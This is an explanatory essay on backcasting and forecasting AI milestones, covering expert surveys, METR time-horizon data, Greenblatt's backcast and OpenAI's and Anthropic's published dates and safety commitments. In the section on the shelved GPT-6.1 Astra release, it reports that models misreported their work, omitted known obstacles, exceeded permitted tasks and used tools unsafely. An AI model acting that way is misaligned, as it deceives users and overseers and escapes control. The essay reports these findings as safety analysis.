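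The milestone for explanations is harder to score. A chatbot will readily give reasons for its answer, but experiments have shown that these reasons can leave out what changed the answer. The milestone was reached early if it means text that a person can follow, but it has not yet been reached if it means an account that a doctor could rely on when checking a diagnosis.

The roadmap also assigned the basic research to universities and described industry as mostly interested in practical, near-term solutions. It warned that without answers to foundational questions, industrial applications would "bring limited innovations". But companies produced most of the advances in language models, by spending far more on computing than any university could. OpenAI had published GPT-2, an early language model, six months before the roadmap. The US government started funding national AI research institutes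 in 2020, much as the workshops had proposed, but this doesn't explain why the dialogue milestones came early.

### What researchers expected in 2019

A survey from the same autumn is a useful comparison because its respondents gave forecasts instead of steps towards a goal. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 296 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some questions repeated those in a 2016 survey. The dates below are those by which the researchers, taken together, gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

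| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | mid-2021 | Not asked | July 2019 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | late 2033 | 2024 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | mid-2020 | late 2022 | Not by January 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | No known case |

Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, researchers moved the predicted dates for 13 of 18 milestones closer, even though the later survey used a stricter definition. In 2016 a milestone only had to be feasible for a leading laboratory within a year, while in 2019 somebody had to achieve it and make it public. The date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, moved forward by 29 years. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored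 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. The model had far more computing time than a student gets, and it didn't sit the exam under contest conditions.

The Atari forecast shows that experts may know little about work that is nearly finished. Most of them answered five or six months before DeepMind announced its result, yet their combined forecast put it about four years away. The forecast date for the bestseller moved by 25 years in three years, which Zhang and colleagues think may reflect progress in language models. The forecasters seem to have noticed that progress, which the community roadmap largely missed, but a forecast is much easier to revise than a research plan, which has to go through a series of workshops.

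Even so, the early arrivals don't show that the researchers were generally too cautious. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied about 1.7, and one was met. Neither difference is statistically significant, but at that point the forecasts looked slightly too optimistic, if anything.

Forecast dates also depended on how the question was worded. Researchers gave much shorter timelines for AI that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker when they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when they were asked for the chance by a given year. Zhang and colleagues report a difference of 57%, but this treats a regression coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage, and the coefficient implies a difference of about 43%. An error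 of a few years in such a forecast may therefore be due as much to the wording of the question as to the course of AI development.

### A four-year deadline for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team and committed to solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people, by July 2027. Aligning it means making it reliably act as its developers intend. The deadline came partly from backcasting, since OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive before 2030 and a way of controlling it had to exist first. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike were to lead the work, which would start by building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one.

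The team published its first large study that December. It trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, to simulate people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The strong model did better than the weaker one, but not as well as it did when trained on correct answers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other groups. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised 20%.

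The deadline is still nine months away and OpenAI has continued to work on alignment, so nobody can yet judge whether the date was accurate. No laboratory claims to have solved the problem. But the promise of computing power would have been an excellent signpost. If outsiders had been able to see the share the team actually received, they could have learned within months that the plan was in trouble, without needing a view on how hard alignment is.

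### Do the errors run in one direction?

Physical automation has mostly come late. DARPA's vehicle took more than a decade longer than planned, private cars are years behind ERTRAC's dates, and household robots remain rare. Language and mathematics milestones have come early, but only compared with dates set after about 2016. DARPA's conversational assistant was three decades late, and Japan's translation machine was more than two decades late. In 2019, these delays would have been a good reason to add years to any date for conversation, but the later dates would have been wrong.

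Part of the contrast comes from what the milestones measure. The 2019 roadmap's language milestones required only that a system be able to do something, while ERTRAC's dates are for vehicles that ordinary people can use on public roads. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, with researchers working the pedals, so automated driving would look much closer to schedule if its roadmap had required only a demonstration. If the language milestones had required a chatbot to practise law without supervision, progress in language would look late.

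The remaining difference has a lot to do with reliability. Suppose that a car has to handle 50 junctions on a trip and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of a trip without a mistake is

*0.99^50 = 0.61.*

To complete 999 trips in 1,000 without a mistake, a self-driving car has to handle each junction correctly about 99.998% of the time, which means cutting its error rate by a factor of 500, from about 1% to 0.002%. By contrast, a person who uses a chatbot to draft a letter can correct one sentence in a hundred and still save time. Language models could also learn from existing text, while a robot company has to collect much of its data by running robots.

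Angry Birds doesn't fit this explanation. It is played on a screen, mistakes do no harm, and respondents to both surveys expected it to be reached first of all the milestones listed. A likely reason for the delay is that the largest laboratories had little interest in it. A milestone may be technically easy and still come late because nobody with enough money wants to reach it, and under the 2019 survey's stricter definition that counts as a miss.

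The early arrivals are also less independent than they look. The 2019 roadmap lists extended dialogue, the textbook exercises and the return to earlier topics separately, but all three came from the same advance in language models. Counting them as three errors exaggerates the evidence that experts are too cautious about language. The delays in driving are also related, since every carmaker needed similar sensors and waited for the same rules.

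## Can backcasting date the next milestones in AI capability?

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave hardly any milestones for the time in between. Later that year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt derived some in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by assuming that powerful AI would exist in March 2027 and working back through 2026. He gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, so his dates show when AI companies would need to reach each milestone for the prediction to hold, and he expected them to miss most of the dates.

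### The milestones for 2026

Greenblatt first defined the goal, powerful AI, as AI that can do AI research with virtually no human help and can also take over most other research and office work that people do remotely. He would count the prediction as false if AI clearly couldn't do any of this at the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt took the order and spacing of the steps from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI reaches about the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt estimated that real AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had put it in June 2025, 27 months before that point. His timeline had to reach powerful AI by March 2027, only 17 months away, so he shortened each interval to about 60% of its length in the scenario. For example, the scenario allows six months between AI that codes better than the best engineers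 and powerful AI, and Greenblatt allowed 3.5. He filled in the earlier dates largely by judgement.

Most of his milestones state how long a task AI can complete, which he proposed to check against data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

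*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),*

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt guessed that for engineering tasks inside an AI company, which are messier than METR's, the equivalent length is half of h. The table uses his conversion, with an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week.

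| Due | Tasks that AI completes more often than not | METR horizon needed | Engineers' speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 16 hours | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | 160 hours | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | "Many months" | Over 1,000 hours, if this means at least three months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | All research engineering | No equivalent | AI works without engineers |

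### How the task lengths turned out

Anthropic met the March milestone roughly on time, if the conversion is right. Its Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. However, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which converts to between a third of a working day and four working days. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR can take a long time to publish its measurements, so Anthropic may have had such a model by March.

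METR's data can't determine whether the June and September milestones are met. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Few of those tasks were long enough to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 160-hour one. The backcast required a 160-hour horizon by June, while the existing trend pointed to one much closer to 20 hours.

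OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a more direct check, because it covers the work that OpenAI's researchers give to their AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, OpenAI hadn't reached Greenblatt's March milestone by October, and was far from the later ones. For June, one of his examples was AI usually succeeding at writing production-ready software to run a large language model on a new type of chip. OpenAI's agents had a 25% success rate at writing code to run and serve models, which was among their weakest areas.

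These figures probably understate progress somewhat. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI also counts only what agents finish on their own, and its tasks may differ from the random sample of engineering work that Greenblatt had in mind. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap between a few hours and two weeks.

On METR's type of curve, OpenAI's agents had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, if tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours count as 5.7. That length doubled about every five months. If OpenAI's best agents were at least as good at METR's tasks in October as Mythos Preview had been in May, Greenblatt's conversion factor should have been below 0.2, not 0.5. That would also cast doubt on the March milestone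 at Anthropic.

Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, since it has stronger models that it hasn't released. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic would have had to move from that stage to automating all of its research engineering by the end of December.

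METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse when a task needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

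### Greenblatt's own forecast

Greenblatt also extrapolated METR's trend to the end of 2026. He expected a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May, about seven months early. Forecasters who used the same data made similar errors. In January, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In early March, by then working at METR, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

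Part of the early arrival comes from a change in the test. After Greenblatt wrote, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. If estimates for later models rose by similar amounts, 16 hours on the old tasks would correspond to between 18 and 25 hours on the new ones. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16" on the new tasks then wouldn't quite show that it had reached 16 hours on the old ones, though it was still months ahead of the trend.

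Greenblatt expected AI at the end of 2026 to look much like the March 2026 milestone in his backcast. This forecast was too cautious for METR's tasks and may turn out too optimistic for OpenAI's internal work. The milestone was the same in both cases, so a backcaster needs to specify the test as well as the task length.

### Faster engineers and faster progress

The milestones for engineers' productivity look much better than those for task length. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Greenblatt's backcast required only a fivefold speed-up for engineers in September. But METR's figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and they cover more than engineers. People can also badly misjudge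 how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Even a correct figure for engineers wouldn't show how fast AI itself is improving. Research also depends on ideas and on computing time for experiments, and these don't speed up just because the code is ready sooner. If engineering takes up a share s of the work and becomes x times faster, then in the simplest model

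*overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/x).*

Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The formula gives the same result if s is 46%, and even infinitely fast engineers would then not quite double the pace. A company's staff could therefore be 12 times as productive while its models improve only twice as fast.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, ranges from 1.3 to 3. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*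 adds that METR's team had some disagreements and that the estimate covers well-specified tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's forecasts were therefore too low for METR's task horizon and probably for the pace of AI progress, but he was right to doubt the steep path to March 2027.

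The doubling may not apply to other companies. OpenAI's internal version of a similar benchmark index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts the industry's pace at 14 points a year since late 2024. By those figures, OpenAI is improving only about 17% faster than the industry.

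A milestone defined by a number can still be disputed after it has apparently been reached. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, but Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the November findings as showing that they have. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply posted by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

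### OpenAI's two dates

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goals of having an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are commitments, though rather soft ones. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described them as the internal goals it plans around, and said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "intern" milestone, which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it reported that agents working alone completed only 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, because an intern can ask for help, but whether OpenAI met its date depends heavily on how much help it allows. Someone who took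 "intern" to mean a system that finishes several days' work unaided would say that OpenAI had missed the date.

The second target is harder to meet just by choosing a convenient definition, since an automated researcher presumably must work without most of that help. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards March 2028 but has given no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it thinks success is likely or has merely chosen an ambitious date.

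### Adding up the gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 copies of this system for every research engineer it employs, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. They fitted an S-curve to the best AI scores, which suggested that AI would reach the level of the best humans in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made separate estimates. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months.

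| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
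| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding up the medians underestimates the total, because a gap can turn out far longer than its median but only a little shorter. Lifland's median for large codebases is three months, but his 80% range runs from half a month to 18 months, which implies an average of about eight months. The forecasters therefore ran simulations that drew a length for each gap and added the lengths. The simulations made long gaps tend to occur together, on the grounds that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. They also shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

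AI 2027's "Timelines Forecast" breaks a defined endpoint, a superhuman coder, into the steps it requires, as a backcast does. But it estimates the arrival date instead of fixing it in advance, which makes it a forecast. Lifland's median was 2028, with an 80% range from 2025 to beyond 2050, while Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland changed the model and his median moved to 2030.

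Another correction followed in December. The forecasters had meant AI's effect on the pace of research to grow slowly at first. In one example, progress was supposed to be 1.87 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder, but an error in the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error made the median date about nine months earlier. Listing the steps separately helped outsiders find weak assumptions, but it did not protect against an error that affected every step.

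In early 2026 the team that wrote the scenario graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify was about two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that rate, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive in early 2028. Since then, observers have disagreed about whether AI is behind the scenario at all. Mowshowitz concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluded from data on internal work at OpenAI and Google that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do, and that the error is growing.

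Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, because Mowshowitz compares how much AI speeds up AI research, while Naam compares the tasks that agents can finish with 80% reliability. In the scenario, research speeds up because AI can do longer tasks. If Anthropic's research has sped up this much while agents still fail at most day-long tasks, the scenario has the order of events partly wrong, and the mistake carried over into Greenblatt's milestones.

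### How far the comparison with energy holds

Net zero emissions can be measured in tonnes, and the experts who disagree about how to reach it mostly agree on what it is. They don't agree on when AI becomes "powerful" or makes a superhuman coder. In another model in the same forecast, which extends METR's trend, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take people ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Starting from 15 minutes, with a doubling every 4.5 months, AI would get to six-week tasks in less than four years and to ten-year tasks in just over six. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as the forecasters thought quite possible, the difference shrinks from 28 months to about eight. Any number of doublings would then fit into 45 months, since

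*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45.*

Under that assumption, the forecast date depends mainly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the definition of the endpoint.

An energy planner also knows most of what the end state needs. A hydrogen-fuelled steelworks, for example, needs a furnace, a pipeline and a supplier. Nobody has a reliable list like this for AI research. In the forecasters' table, the row for "anything else" accounts for 9% to 20% of the totals, and Lifland's 80% range for it is one to 30 months. Good research judgement may well be a prerequisite for powerful AI, although the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require it. OpenAI's staff say that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. Some steps on today's lists may also prove unnecessary, as with the 2019 research roadmap.

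The most dependable calculation in an energy backcast subtracts the life of equipment from the target year. The IEA, for example, could subtract the life of a car from 2050 to get 2035. This doesn't work for AI models, which a company can replace within days, so a backcaster can't name a year after which the goal is out of reach. Data centres and power lines take years to build, so backcasting could date the orders for them. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, so a schedule for data centres would not have predicted it.

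The time horizon is also a less stable unit than the gigawatt, because some doublings are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so a trend that includes those years may overstate how quickly AI will master longer tasks.

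Tests also run out of difficult questions. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but in its progress report for February it already described the new set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). A milestone for 2028 may have to be defined by a test that doesn't exist yet. Adding longer tasks won't resolve every objection either. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, for anyone to infer much from the results about AI replacing workers.

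One alternative is to compare what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement. METR has tried this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. For the six AI models METR tried, the budget at which an agent stops being cheaper than a person was between zero and $3,300. This scale has no obvious upper limit, so it could remain useful in a roadmap for longer, but METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain and comes from a single contest.

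AI helps develop its own successors, which makes any fixed growth rate doubtful. Solar power has a milder feedback, since selling more panels makes them cheaper. If 42.5 months of work remain at the old pace, as in Lifland's column, the work would take 33 months at 1.3 times that pace, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, and 14 months at 3 times, the high end. It would take even less time if the pace kept rising.

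Finally, AI companies may pause development on purpose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, and several competitors supported him. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September after safety incidents and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. By late November it had released a newer model, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so the pauses seem to have delayed its products by weeks at most. A longer pause could delay every milestone without showing that the technology was harder than expected.

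*Timelines Forecast* explicitly excludes government or voluntary slowdowns, so a reader who wants an ordinary forecast has to account for them. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a pause, and a pause long enough to prevent it has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 35%. Energy roadmaps usually have the opposite problem, because their dates assume that governments will act to speed things up.

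### Checking a forecast for consistency

Backcasting can still show what else a person has to believe to expect something by a given date. Going from one-day tasks in March 2026 to two-week tasks in June required task length to double every 27 days. METR had measured a doubling every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if it counted only from 2024. Someone who expected powerful AI by early 2027 and fairly smooth progress therefore had to explain why progress was about to become more than three times as fast. Readers could ask for that explanation in 2025 without first agreeing on what powerful AI was.

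Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. If engineers were working about three times as fast by June 2026 and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. These figures allow a check on Greenblatt himself. If the June milestone were strictly necessary, then

*0.06 = P(milestone) × 0.15,*

which would mean that he gave the milestone a 40% chance. He can't have believed that, since he expected AI to be doing one-day tasks in December. He must have thought that powerful AI could arrive without the milestone, for example through a late breakthrough. If he gave the milestone a 10% chance, his figures imply a 5% chance of powerful AI even after a miss.

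Missing the milestone should therefore have barely changed Greenblatt's forecast, but it should have greatly changed the forecast of anyone who agreed with Anthropic. Someone who gave the milestone a 60% chance, and powerful AI by early 2027 an 80% chance if it was met and 5% if it wasn't, would have started at 50% overall and should now be at 5%. Publishing such figures would have made it easier to hold Anthropic to its prediction. Amodei did predict that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but this was a poor indicator of progress, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster even with AI probably writing most of their code.

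The same check works for OpenAI's automated researcher. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed tasks of just over two hours about half the time. If an automated researcher has to do the same with tasks that take a month, or 167 hours, the task length would have to double every 2.7 months to reach that level by March 2028. That is almost twice as fast as it grew between March and October. Agents would have to manage two-day tasks by June 2027, which OpenAI could measure and publish. If week-long tasks are enough, the length would only have to double every four months, slightly faster than the recent pace. OpenAI hasn't said which task length it means by a researcher, so it could be nearly on schedule or far behind.

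## When is it responsible to publish a dated AI milestone?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Publishing that date lets outsiders ask whether its agents are improving fast enough to meet it. Dates also give other people time to prepare. The arguments against publishing them mostly concern how people react to a date and whether anyone should treat the capability as a goal.

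### What dates are good for

Readers can prove a date wrong only if they can tell whether the milestone has happened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a bad milestone because it is hard to tell when it has been reached. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2026 the company released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it likely marked the onset of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from the words OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used to end the press briefing. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion. If OpenAI had promised AGI by the end of 2026, people would now be arguing about whether it had kept the promise.

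Dates also show how much people disagree. In 2025, Anthropic and Greenblatt could both have said that powerful AI might arrive soon. Once there was a date to put a probability on, readers could see how far apart they were and ask what each expected by the following summer.

The practical argument for publishing a date is that preparation takes years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI safety commitments tied to capabilities, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He suggests that an AI company estimate when its models will have a dangerous ability and plan which protections it must have by then. Anthropic had told him and other readers of its policy that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready. A government that has to train inspectors or pass a law needs a similar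 estimate, and it usually knows less than the companies about upcoming models.

### What can go wrong

Giving a single year suggests more knowledge than anyone has. The *AI 2027* scenario has a year in its title, although Lifland's range for the arrival of a superhuman coder covered more than two decades. Forecasters can avoid false precision by giving the probability that a milestone will arrive by each of several years. Some readers will still remember only one year, just as they forget the condition attached to a required date. It helps to put each year and its probability in the same sentence.

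Forecasters may also lose credibility when a date passes and nothing has happened. Suppose someone publishes five independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the forecaster will probably look like an alarmist even if every figure was right. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying "there is a 90% chance that this will not have happened by mid-2028" or by grading their old forecasts in public, as the *AI 2027* team and Cotra did. But neither helps a company that has promised customers a product, because its customers will have made plans that depend on it.

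A more serious worry is that dates make companies race. Chipmakers' efforts to beat their shared roadmap were welcome, but an AI company that sees a rival's date of March 2028 might cut its safety testing to be ready in 2027. The usual reply is that AI companies race anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a "heated battle" for business customers, and each can test the other's products. An outsider's forecast therefore probably adds little pressure, but a developer's own commitment adds more because it gives staff a deadline and investors a date to expect results.

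Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as the field's overarching goal. They argue that the term's popularity creates an "illusion of consensus", when researchers disagree about what AGI is and what they want from it, and that choosing a definition is partly a political and ethical decision. OpenAI's definition, for example, measures success by economic value, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a contentious basis for research goals. They want the field to pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

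A forecaster can reply that expecting something isn't the same as wanting it, which is a good defence of forecast dates but not of committed dates or backcasts. Climate planners can justify their goal by pointing to an international agreement on limiting warming, but there is no comparable agreement to build AGI. Replacing AGI with a measurable capability would make the goal less vague. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise researchers for chasing top scores on benchmarks that poorly reflect real use, and a date attached to a benchmark would encourage more of that.

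### The October release that didn't happen

A release date puts pressure on a company to ship a model before it is safe. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's internal tests found that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, for instance by not accurately disclosing what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. The model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

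InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to train new GPT-6 models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra and to investigate the causes of the problems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

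According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. If OpenAI published the score a model needs for release along with its release date, outsiders could check whether a replacement had met the same standard.

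The case shows that a company will give up a date for safety when the delay is short. It is weaker evidence about public promises, because the October date seems to have been an internal plan that became widely known only when OpenAI dropped it. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra during the delay. Abandoning a date that investors had relied on for years would be much harder.

### Backcasting the safeguards

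The main alternative is to set dates for safeguards instead of capabilities. People who disagree about whether anyone should build a powerful AI system can still agree that certain protections must work before it exists. This makes the protections a better goal for a backcast. The calculation is

*start date = early plausible arrival − lead time.*

Suppose a dangerous capability has a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a safeguard takes two years to build. Work must start in mid-2026 for the safeguard to be ready by the earlier date, but a planner who uses the 2032 median will start in mid-2030. The table assumes the chance rises steadily between the two dates.

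| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance that the capability arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | 10% |
| End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 15% |
| Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 30% |
| Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 | 50% |

The median is a poor choice because being two years late may be far worse than being two years early. Even the 10% date reflects a choice about how much risk to accept, and someone who wanted a 1% risk would have had to start even earlier. The lead time matters just as much, since a team that starts in mid-2026 faces a 20% chance of being too late if the safeguard takes three years instead of two.

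OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra places the model at "High" for biological risks, the level below "Critical". But it says the company has begun preparing for Critical by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

The subtraction works for protections that engineers know how to build, such as secure storage for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not for unsolved research problems. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that nobody could reliably stop users from "jailbreaking" models, or tricking them into breaking their rules, and that there was no guarantee of a solution by any particular time. OpenAI still found regressions in jailbreak resistance when it tested GPT-6.2. When the lead time is unknown, the plan has to specify what the company will do if the capability arrives before the safeguard.

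### The cost of preparing too early

Starting early can waste money and effort. In the example above, each year of delay adds ten percentage points to the chance of being too late. Spending $200 million to start a year earlier is worthwhile only if the technology would cause more than $2 billion of damage by arriving before protections are ready, since 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million. For a catastrophic weapon the damage could be far greater, but for many ordinary harms it would be better to wait.

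Early safeguards may also be the wrong ones. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warns that many of the tests and protections then in development could look ill-conceived after another year or two. If a government has written them into law by then, companies may have to keep paying for protections that no longer help. A model that refuses too many requests is also less useful to users, such as a biologist with a legitimate question.

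Planners can reduce this drawback by starting with measures that help against many dangers. Karnofsky's example is security for model weights, which would help even against risks that nobody has thought of yet. Filters for a particular kind of request can wait until engineers know more about the model. He also argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) for releasing imperfect risk management early and improving it through use, as companies do with AI products. This approach is reasonable for testing procedures, which are easy to change, but less reasonable for laws.

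### Capabilities as triggers

Karnofsky's if-then commitments don't need a date. A developer promises to delay deployment or development if a model has a certain capability and certain protections aren't in place. In his main example, the capability is advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. People can support this commitment whether they expect the capability next year or doubt it will ever arrive.

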